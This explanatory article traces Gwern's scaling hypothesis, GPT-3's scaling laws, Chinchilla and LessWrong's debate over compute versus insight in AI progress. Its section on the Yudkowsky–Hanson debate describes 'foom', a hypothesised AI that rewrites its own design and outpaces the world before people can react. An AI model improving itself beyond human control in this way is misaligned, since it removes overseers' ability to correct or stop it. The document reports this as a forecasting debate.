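# Gwern's scaling hypothesis and LessWrong's turn toward compute

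## What LessWrong expected before GPT-3

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks grow more intelligent as they get larger and train on more, and more varied, data. Its best-known statement is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who publishes long research essays on his own website. He wrote it in response to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. The essay became a reference point on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 and that became one of the main places to argue about the dangers of advanced AI. A sister site, the Alignment Forum, opened in 2018 for technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit whose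 papers shaped how many users of both sites pictured the arrival of AI.

On the insight-centred view, advanced AI depended mainly on new ideas about how intelligence works. On the rival compute-centred view, the pace of progress depends mainly on growth in computing power. GPT-3 was relevant to the dispute because its developers had changed little except the scale and had measured the effect.

### Parameters, compute and loss

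A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Training adjusts them gradually to improve the network's predictions. A language model's first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the reported loss is the average over many tokens.

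Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. Researchers often measure it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates these quantities. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, trained eight models of between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and plotted loss against compute. For models that make efficient use of their compute, the trend is

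L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C the compute in petaflop/s-days. Multiplying C by ten multiplies L by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.895, so every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by roughly 10%. At GPT-3's budget of about 3,640 petaflop/s-days the formula gives a loss of 1.73, which corresponds to a typical probability of 18% on the correct token. Ten times the budget gives 1.55, or 21%. To halve the loss, a developer would need nearly two million times the compute. The returns are steady, then, but they are expensive, and the formula covers only the prediction of text. Which abilities come with a lower loss is something researchers have to find out by testing the model.

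GPT-3 had almost the same architecture as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in total. Training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern put the cost at roughly $5 million in 2020 dollars, an extravagant sum for a machine-learning experiment but a small one for a government or large company.

GPT-3's striking result was few-shot learning. Developers had usually adapted a language model to a particular task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead put between ten and a hundred examples in the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues reported 86.4% accuracy this way, against a previous record of 68.0%. The same prompt format lowered their smallest model's accuracy by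 almost 20%, so the ability to use examples had grown with model size. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, also described few-shot behaviour as mostly absent in GPT-2.

GPT-3's results were uneven. It scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, while a much smaller model with task-specific training reached 36.6%. Still, Brown and colleagues could answer critics who had argued shortly before that larger machines and datasets were the wrong approach, because doubling a model's size had improved results on LAMBADA by only 1.5%.

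### The case for insight

People doubted that scale alone would be enough long before LessWrong existed. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, held in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his student Hans Moravec recalled the joke version of this view, that the work needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

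In MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues called AI "primarily a software problem that will require new insight" and described this as the predominant opinion in the field. They warned that if hardware keeps improving while the software is missing, whoever finds the software may already have a large supply of fast machines to run it on. This situation is usually called a hardware overhang, and it was one reason to expect that AI would arrive abruptly.

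In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias about how abruptly AI would advance. They later gathered the posts into a book, with a transcript of a live rematch from 2011. Yudkowsky defended a scenario the participants called "foom", in which a single AI system becomes able to improve its own design, each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and it surpasses the rest of the world before anyone can react.

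Yudkowsky (2013) gave the fullest defence of this scenario in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long MIRI report that the book also includes. The central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky compared it with the multiplication factor k of a nuclear pile. If k is below one, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. If k is slightly above one, AI grows roughly as the world economy does, a position he attributed to Hanson. If k is far above one, the result is an intelligence explosion.

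Yudkowsky thought k would be large because of software. Part of his reasoning was that an AI can rewrite its own code within hours, while a new generation of chips takes years. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than six-thousandfold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. A system free to choose would therefore work on its algorithms first and leave improvements that require chip factories until last.

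Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If size alone explained the difference in intelligence, evolution should have produced it quickly, because natural selection can easily change the size of an organ. It took millions of years, so most of the difference probably lies in better algorithms. Differences among people also suggest this, since the mathematician John von Neumann far outproduced his contemporaries without a brain twice the normal size. Natural selection has no foresight and works by random mutation, yet it produced these improvements without any sign that each step was harder than the one before. Engineers or an AI that understood what they were doing ought to find more of them.

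Yudkowsky concluded from this that there is no fixed amount of computing power at which AI arrives, because how much intelligence a given amount of hardware yields depends on the algorithms running on it, and the algorithms keep changing. He thought it "entirely pointless" to predict when AI would arrive by extending Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward cheaper and denser chips.

Yudkowsky was less dismissive of hardware in the report than that phrase suggests. He observed that hominid brains grew as their algorithms improved. If extra neurons had been of little use, a more efficient brain would have shrunk to save energy, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. He allowed that somebody with money might set off an intelligence explosion by applying unprecedented computing power to algorithms "which don't entirely fail to scale", and he wrote that size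 was a kind of investment he knew relatively little about.

These concessions matter because they concern the weakest point of the evolutionary argument, which rests on a fourfold change in brain size that happened alongside changes in the brain's design. Yudkowsky himself said that one can learn very little from the fossil record about what larger brains would do with constant algorithms. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and used nearly the same algorithm, and the fossil record contains no comparable experiment.

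### Hanson's disagreement

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the transition to AI to be gradual, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades or centuries. He also argued in the debate that superintelligent machines would owe their abilities mainly to a vast stock of mental content and to computing resources, and that by comparison "their general architectural innovations will be minor additions".

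Hanson's wider view differed from the scaling hypothesis, though that sentence sounds like an early version of it and some later readers took it as one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he argued that innovation in almost every field consists of many small steps. He noted that the few most-cited academic papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and that the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 rose without any jump that dwarfed the rest. He thought intelligence should similarly be a large collection of tools, most of them useful for only some problems, which people would have to build one after another.

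Hanson gave computing power more weight than Yudkowsky did but still expected AI much later than most people on LessWrong. A single network that learns translation, arithmetic and trivia from one training task fits his remark about architecture well, but fits poorly with his expectation that separate tools would slowly accumulate.

### Forecasts from hardware

Some people did tie the arrival of AI to computing power. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers' computers do. He blamed the field's slow start on hardware, because the computers used in typical AI projects stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, which he rated as barely insect-level.

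Moravec's estimate for the brain starts from the retina, because engineers understand its function fairly well. The retina performs about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. As a check, Moravec noted that the chess computer Deep Blue had drawn level with Garry Kasparov at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the total. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. By extending the trend in prices, he predicted that cheap machines would have the required power in the 2020s.

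An obvious weakness of the forecast is that Moravec kept revising it. In the 2004 retrospective he listed his successive estimates of the brain's power: 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s, 10^13 in the mid-1980s, and 10^14 in the 1990s. His expected date also moved later, from about ten years away, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, to about 2030 for a personal computer. A fast enough machine is also of no use without a program to run on it, which was Yudkowsky's objection to all such graphs.

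Moravec expected large programs to learn most of their content from examples, on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the machines that would later run them. If one of his instructions is roughly equal to one operation in GPT-3's training, his brain-equivalent computer would have taken a hundred years to train GPT-3, and the factory computer about five weeks.

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) was the clearest early statement of a compute-centred view on LessWrong. The site's founding essays relied on evolutionary psychology, which describes the mind as many specialised mechanisms, each shaped by natural selection for its own job. If that is right, building artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires discovering many mechanisms. Cannell argued instead that the brain starts with a small set of innate components and learns nearly everything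 else through one general learning procedure.

Cannell cited a study published in 2000 in which researchers rerouted the visual nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That tissue developed the features of visual cortex and supported a cruder form of sight. Blind people who navigate by echoes also use "visual" cortex to process them. Cannell also pointed to the recent success of deep learning, which runs simple learning algorithms on fast parallel chips. He concluded that AGI could come around the time when people can train artificial networks with about as many neurons and synapses as a brain. At the time, a single graphics chip could handle about 10 million neurons and 10 billion synapses. The brain has about 10,000 times as many of each, a gap he thought a large organisation might soon close. He sided with Hanson on the 2008 debate.

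A commenter under the article objected that deep learning needed enormous datasets, such as a million sentence pairs for mediocre translation, while people learn from far less. The commenter concluded that the brain must start with more built-in knowledge than Cannell allowed. GPT-3 was only a partial counterexample, because it could learn a task from a few dozen examples but only after pretraining on 300 billion tokens, far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

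In his 2016 essay "Prosaic AI alignment", Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, argued that developers might reach AGI by scaling up familiar techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He urged safety researchers to prepare for that case even if it was only plausible and not the most likely, because a method for aligning such systems would have to exist before the systems themselves.

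Yudkowsky took DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. The program learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself and surpassed its predecessors within weeks. In comments in October 2017, Yudkowsky stressed that it did without centuries of human knowledge of the game and had a simpler design than earlier versions. The result fits an explanation based on compute about as well. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites OpenAI's estimate that training the program took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of what GPT-3 would use.

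In the AI Impacts interview, eight months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away. He granted that AlphaGo was a jump, but said it was in keeping with the jumps of the previous seventy years of computing. He also said experienced researchers could list the simplifying assumptions that had made Go tractable.

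## Gwern's argument that scale is enough

Gwern had been a sceptic himself. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he recalled that when he first became interested in AI, between 2004 and 2010, people who tied intelligence to computing power seemed to him to be doing "numerology", because nobody then had a general algorithm that improved with more compute. He still had doubts in early 2020. Results from several large language models suggested to him that returns were starting to diminish, and he thought developers might struggle to justify going beyond about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its loss stayed close to the predicted curve, so he concluded that he had been wrong. He estimated that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million to train.

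The predicted curve came from OpenAI's own researchers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Most were Transformers, the design that GPT-3 also uses. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. Within this one family of networks, size mattered far more than the details of design. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, for example, changed the loss by only a few percent.

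### The pretraining thesis

Gwern used what he called the pretraining thesis to argue that a model becomes more intelligent as its loss falls, which the loss curve alone does not show. The thesis is that people's writing reflects logic, cause and effect, the behaviour of objects and the intentions of other people, so a model that predicts this writing well enough must have learned something about all of these.

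He illustrated the thesis with a series of loss levels, measured in bits per character. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so a model with a loss of 8 bits is guessing at random among 256 possible characters. The figures are rough estimates from his experience watching small networks train.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
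| 3–4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| below 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| about 2 | Enough for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Human performance |

Most of the improvement comes early and from shallow knowledge. Gwern illustrates the later gains with the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned which names go with which gender assigns equal probability to "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so predicting the pronoun perfectly would lower the average loss by only about 0.014 bits per character. A reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but it barely affects the loss. Contradictions over longer stretches, such as a character who is alive in one sentence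 and dead ten sentences later, affect it even less.

Training still rewards any reduction in loss, however small. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common associations, it can correct most of its remaining errors only by keeping track of facts, people and arguments. Gwern inferred that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, and that to predict every text as well as a person can, a model would have to understand what a person understands.

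How well people predict text is uncertain. Claude Shannon estimated it in 1951 by asking people to guess the next character, and a paper Gwern quoted gives his estimate as 0.6 to 1.3 bits. Gwern put the best models more than 0.4 bits behind people, but if people score 1.1 bits or worse, that gap disappears.

### Why large networks generalise

A large network could in principle lower its loss by memorising its training text. Gwern argues that it learns general rules instead because it contains a vast number of smaller sub-models, each fitting the data in a different way. Sub-models that only memorise tend to make conflicting predictions that average out, which leaves the network biased toward simple solutions.

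Early in training the memorisers have an advantage because they learn fastest. A table of tens of thousands of sums may take up no more room in the network than a procedure for addition. But text from across the internet contains far more sums. The table has to grow with the examples while the procedure stays the same size, so eventually the procedure predicts better for its size. At that point, Gwern argued, the simplest accurate model of arithmetic "just is arithmetic". He explained few-shot learning the same way. When a model trains on thousands of slightly different tasks, a general method for picking up tasks from context takes up less room than a separate solution for each. GPT-2 was perhaps too small for this, or had not trained on enough data.

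Gwern only suggested this account, drawing on several unsettled lines of research. Some of the results he cited fit it. In CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and did worse on others, while programs trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

Gwern called his own argument logically impeccable but said it had never convinced him, because it proves too little. Computer scientists know of several algorithms that would solve any problem given an impossibly large computer, and pretraining might have been another of these. It might have needed more text than exists, absurdly larger networks, or a different architecture for abstract thought. The networks might also have gone on absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. GPT-3's performance changed his mind, though he conceded that,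 as far as he knew, nobody had predicted in numbers at what size its abilities would appear.

He even supposed that older recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, would probably have worked as well, only less efficiently. Kaplan and colleagues had found that one such network, the LSTM, matched Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has to use more of the preceding text. Since few-shot learning depends on using a long prompt, the choice of architecture probably mattered more than Gwern allowed.

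### The strong and weak hypotheses

Gwern defined the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that, once researchers have a scalable architecture, one they can use fairly uniformly for many kinds of problem, they can simply train larger networks on more data. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks in the data. He cited Cannell's 2015 article on the brain as a precedent and compared the growth of networks to evolution, since human brains look much like enlarged primate brains. Yudkowsky had also compared humans with other primates, but to argue that better algorithms mattered most.

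The weak scaling hypothesis also gives compute a large role. It holds that researchers must find the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. They can then scale up each module and use compute to help search for the next.

Gwern attributed the strong version to OpenAI, naming Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei as believers, and the weak version to DeepMind, particularly its co-founder Demis Hassabis. He was unsure about another co-founder, Shane Legg. He cited Agent57, a game-playing program that combines many separate techniques, as an example of DeepMind's approach. He thought Google Brain was too concerned with practical products to hold either position firmly. He inferred these views as an outsider from what the laboratories published and said, and used his inferences to predict how the laboratories would react to GPT-3.

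Few-shot learning was better evidence for the strong version than a benchmark record would have been, because OpenAI had not built a component for it. It did not settle the dispute, since a supporter of the weak version could accept that text prediction scales and still expect planning or long-term memory to need separate inventions.

### The loss calculation

*The Scaling Hypothesis* compares GPT-2's loss of about 3.3 with GPT-3's 1.73 and describes the drop as a halving. To estimate what might come next, Gwern applies the compute formula to a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute budget, which gives a loss of 1.24, nearly 30% lower than GPT-3's. He asks what another 30% drop would produce if halving the loss produced so many new abilities.

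The comparison mixes two units. Gwern started from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, and he used base 2, which gives 3.32 bits. Kaplan and colleagues define their loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and Brown and colleagues present GPT-3's curve as a continuation of Kaplan's.

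The numbers confirm that the curve is in nats. At GPT-3's budget of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the older compute law predicts a loss of 1.76 nats, very close to 1.73. For a network of GPT-2's size, 1.5 billion parameters, the law for model size gives

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / 1.5 × 10^9)^0.076 ≈ 2.30

which is the natural logarithm of 10. GPT-2's loss was therefore about 2.30 nats, and the fall to 1.73 is about 25%.

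Even this figure is approximate, because the two models may not have been tested on the same text. GPT-2's perplexity is for WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Brown and colleagues used held-out text from GPT-3's own training mix to track its progress during training. That mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web, and only 22% an enlarged WebText.

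The correction helps Gwern's case. On his figures, a successor with 1,000 times the compute would improve on GPT-3's loss by much less than GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2's. On the corrected figures, the two improvements are about equal, at 0.57 nats (25%) from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 0.49 nats (28%) from GPT-3 to the successor. If abilities depend on loss in a regular way, the successor should differ from GPT-3 about as much as GPT-3 differed from GPT-2. Neither calculation indicates which abilities would appear, and Gwern wrote that he did not know.

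The extrapolation is less secure. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own scaling laws eventually contradict each other. Under their recipe for the best use of compute, data grow slowly, roughly as C^0.27, where C is compute. When data are the limit, loss falls only as D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens, or about C^(−0.03). The compute law predicts a faster fall, C^(−0.05), so at some point it predicts a lower loss than the data can support. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats, though the numerical values could be off by about a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 was already close to it. Gwern allowed that the curve might bend, but only after another 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute.

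### The 2.2-million-fold estimate

In a long footnote, Gwern also estimated how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person. He found few measurements of human performance and guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the human error. Half of 1.73 is about 0.86, so he solved

2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

which gives x ≈ 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. At 2020 prices this would have cost roughly $10 trillion.

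He attached two dates to the result. For 2027, he assumed that the compute of the largest AI projects would keep doubling every 3.4 months, as it had recently, which would require enormous spending. A 2.2-million-fold increase is 21 doublings (Gwern counted 22), or about six years. He added that most people expected the trend to break down soon, and that forecasts like this one were a good reason to think so. For 2038, he used a finding by Hernandez and Brown (2020) that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, every 16 months. Gwern treated this as the fall in total cost, although the study left out cheaper hardware, which would bring the date forward. After 14 halvings, the cost would fall to the order of $1 billion, making the project affordable.

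Both dates depend heavily on the guess about human error. Because the exponent is so small, a modest change in the target loss makes a huge difference to the compute required. Matching the human loss would take about 4,700 times GPT-3's compute if GPT-3's loss were 1.5 times the human loss, and nearly 9 billion times if it were three times the human loss. Gwern's evidence also consisted of perplexities, and halving GPT-3's perplexity is a smaller step than halving its loss. It would lower the loss to 1.04 nats, which the formula reaches at about 41,000 times GPT-3's compute.

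The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the ladder in the main text. Kaplan and colleagues report that a token in their version of WebText averages 4.3 characters. At that rate, GPT-2's loss is about 0.77 bits per character and GPT-3's is about 0.58, which is below the 0.7 that Gwern gave for people. The footnote's human target of 0.86 nats per token would be 0.29 bits per character, less than half of Shannon's lowest estimate. The conversion is rough because the texts differ, but the discrepancy is large. By the ladder's standard, GPT-3 had probably reached human-level prediction in 2020, while still getting most questions wrong on a test of factual knowledge.

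### Chinchilla

Gwern expected scaling to come mainly from adding parameters. This was the standard reading of the scaling laws, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about 5.4 times larger and give it less than twice the data.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice. They trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

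Researchers usually summarise the result as a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. For a successor with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, the older recipe implies about 27 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, while the newer one implies about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. Developers later deliberately went beyond 20 tokens, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

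Chinchilla left the central claim of the scaling hypothesis intact, since it showed how to get more from the same compute with a standard network. It also weakened one objection, the contradiction between the data law and the compute law that had worried the OpenAI researchers. If data grow as C^0.5, the data law allows the loss to fall as about C^(−0.048), almost exactly the rate the compute law predicts, so the contradiction nearly disappears. But this requires much more text, and the need for text had been one of Gwern's own doubts.

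The new work also changed the form of the curve. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, gives the fitted formula as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. E remains however large both become, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The formula Gwern used has no such floor and would eventually fall to zero, so his figures of 1.24 and especially 0.86 may lie below what any model could reach.

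Gwern accepted the new recipe quickly. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, he predicted that parameter counts would stop growing and that Google's PaLM would remain the largest dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter to process every token. He did not think this damaged the hypothesis, and wrote that "the curves have not bent". He also expected the largest vision models to become resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. In a 2025 note he marked that prediction as unproven, which he blamed on the field's shift towards small models.

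### Gwern's later views

An October 2025 editorial note in *The Scaling Hypothesis* answers "roughly, yes" to the question of whether GPT-3 would lead to far larger systems that combine many kinds of data with learning by trial and error. Gwern's most substantial revision of the theory is *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay he began in April 2024 and released in June 2026. In it he still regards intelligence as broadly the result of applying enough compute to a search for programs that predict or optimise well, but he lists several facts that this view does not explain.

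One of them concerns the pretraining thesis directly. Gwern now thinks that even GPT-2 was probably better than people at predicting the next token, although it was far worse at almost everything else. He writes that something is missing from "the simple story we tell", and suggests that people predict the important tokens better. An average over all tokens hides this, for the same reason that the wrong pronoun hardly affected the score in his 2020 example. A model can offset many reasoning failures in that average by knowing names, phrases and spelling slightly better. Human-level loss therefore doesn't prove human-level understanding, though reducing the loss further may still bring new abilities.

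Another puzzle is that people learn from far less data than language models do. Gwern rejects several common explanations. He argues that the enormous amount of data children get through their senses doesn't explain the difference, because most of it is redundant and blind and deaf people often reason normally. He also doubts that the brain has a better learning rule, since no biologically plausible rule that researchers have proposed beats the standard method for training networks.

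Gwern's own explanation revises his 2020 argument that a large enough dataset forces a network to stop memorising. He now suspects that ordinary training on huge datasets lets a network end up with a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts. He had earlier used arithmetic as an example of a rule that models would be forced to learn, but he writes that models at the level of GPT-4 had not fully learned it and still relied on partial methods that failed on hard problems.

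As a remedy, he proposes training a network of 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million words of very varied text. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, would repeatedly rise and fall. The high phases are supposed to throw the network out of solutions based on memory, hence the name "catapulting". He is encouraged by grokking, in which a small network first memorises a set of arithmetic problems but fails on new ones, and then, after much more training, begins to solve those too.

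The Chinchilla formula gives little reason to expect this to work. It implies that even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same loss, a small saving compared with the human advantage. Gwern answers that measurements from ordinary training do not apply to such a different method. He complains that Chinchilla gave researchers an excuse to stop studying very large networks, and so almost nobody has trained one with more than 10 trillion parameters. In the source file of *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he rates his confidence in the idea as "unlikely" and its importance as 10. He suggests testing it first on small models, to see whether catapulting makes them improve faster on the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems.

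## How LessWrong moved toward compute after GPT-3

After GPT-3, discussion on LessWrong soon turned to who would pay for larger models, and when. In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, posted *Are we in an AI overhang?*, warning that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". Gwern had influenced Jones, who wrote in the comments that "AI anxiety" first appeared in his diary on 3 June, with a link to Gwern's May newsletter.

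### The overhang estimate

Jones cited the gap between what GPT-3 had cost and what large companies could spend as evidence of a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that nobody had yet put to use.

Jones estimated the price of compute from two chips. The V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, cost about $10,000 and performed 30 trillion operations per second, which gives about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day when its price is spread over a year. The RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, cost $1,000 and could reach 125 trillion operations per second with its specialised circuits for neural networks, which gives about $25 per petaflop/s-day. Jones treated $25 as a lower bound. He suspected that other bottlenecks kept developers from reaching it, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

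| Price per petaflop/s-day | GPT-3 (3,640 petaflop/s-days) | 100 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3.6 million | $364 million |
| $25 | $91,000 | $9.1 million |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, and about another $20 billion on capital investment. Even at the higher price, the chips for a model 100 times GPT-3 would have cost less than 2% of one company's annual research budget. Jones thought such a project was plausible even if it cost $1 billion or more. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he thought was much further from market.

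He also listed several things other than money that might stop a project of this size:

- OpenAI's scaling laws might break down before a model used even three times GPT-3's compute.
- GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, and the cost of reading more grew with the square of the length.
- A model with 1,000 times the compute would need about 10 trillion tokens of text. Jones thought the world's 130 million books alone held more than that.
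- Engineers knew how to connect 500 chips for one training run, but 500,000 was another matter.
- GPT-3's chips amounted to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies working at 100 times the scale could exhaust the supply.
- Competition might drive profits toward zero, since a company could not protect a trained model the way it protects a drug.
- At 1,000 times the scale, each page of output would cost about $2.

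Jones doubted that most of these obstacles would matter for long. But he conceded that developers might need more than a few months to handle longer texts, connect the chips or increase their supply, and that concession already made his timing doubtful.

### What the other laboratories did

A commenter asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the Transformer, had not already trained a much larger model in private. Gwern replied that Google Brain and DeepMind could easily afford one but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He wrote that OpenAI was betting on the scaling hypothesis as a startup bets on a secret, and that its rivals were too set in their ways to admit a mistake and try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late.

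Another commenter worried about spreading this argument, because OpenAI seemed more concerned with the public good than most laboratories and Gwern had in effect written a persuasive case for competing with it. Jones answered that technology executives would almost certainly ask why a competitor had something they lacked. Someone else pointed out that carmakers had been slow to build electric cars despite knowing for years that they were the future. A LessWrong moderator considered the risk but decided to feature the post, partly because it was already circulating on Hacker News, a technology forum, and partly because open discussion might help people coordinate.

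Nine months later Jones called his post "shrill". No one had announced a model with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. He still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase was very unlikely in that time. He had assumed his reaction to GPT-3 was close to typical, but it was an outlier. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He wrote that the money was still there, but that persuading the people who controlled it was much harder than he had thought, and that he was "not unhappy about this".

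His revised forecast was nearly right. Google announced PaLM about a year later, in April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, or eight times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly 65 times GPT-3's. That was close to the size Jones had feared, but the model appeared 32 months after his post and came from OpenAI itself.

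The delay supports Gwern's claim that conviction was scarcer than money, but his prediction that the rivals would not change course was mostly wrong. When a reader asked for an update two years later, he answered that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling". DeepMind had moved quickly, judging by when it must have started work on Gopher, and Google Brain somewhat more slowly. He still did not think Facebook's laboratory had embraced scaling. It was buying hardware and publishing research that relied on scale, but its best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, scoffed at the idea. Gwern added that he had not really expected DeepMind and Google Brain to do otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2020.

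Gwern misjudged large companies again in his May 2022 review, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He predicted that they would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for instance to rank search results, while startups produced the striking applications. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Google and others rushed to release their own chatbots. In a later note, Gwern called this his "most important wrong prediction". He compared the launch to Sputnik and argued that nobody, even inside OpenAI, could have foreseen how popular a somewhat improved model with a more convenient interface would become.

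That excuses him for missing the date, but it doesn't explain why he twice expected large companies to stay cautious after a rival had shown them what was possible. ChatGPT also changed which models these companies scaled. Gwern had hoped for a larger version of Gato, a DeepMind model that learned games, robotics and conversation together. According to his later notes, that work ended when Google's chief executive merged DeepMind with Google Brain and told the combined lab to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

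### Forecasts based on compute

Jones had asked what companies could afford, and Lukas Finnveden tried to estimate what they would get for the money. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), he extrapolated the test results for the eight models in the GPT-3 paper to larger models.

Finnveden plotted accuracy against loss, because plotting it against model size would have been misleading. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones, so those did better than their size would suggest. He used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate the compute needed for each level of loss. He grouped the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each so that random guessing scored zero and the best possible performance scored one. He fitted straight lines to the results, and also S-shaped curves, because accuracy has to level off near the maximum.

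Most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 performed about as well as the smaller models' results suggested it would. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and a set of questions written to fool language models. Performance on the first two stayed flat for several model sizes and then rose quickly. Finnveden thought this was because the tasks were narrow and became easy once a model had learned the trick. He concluded that scaling alone was less likely to produce a great surprise or to stop working suddenly.

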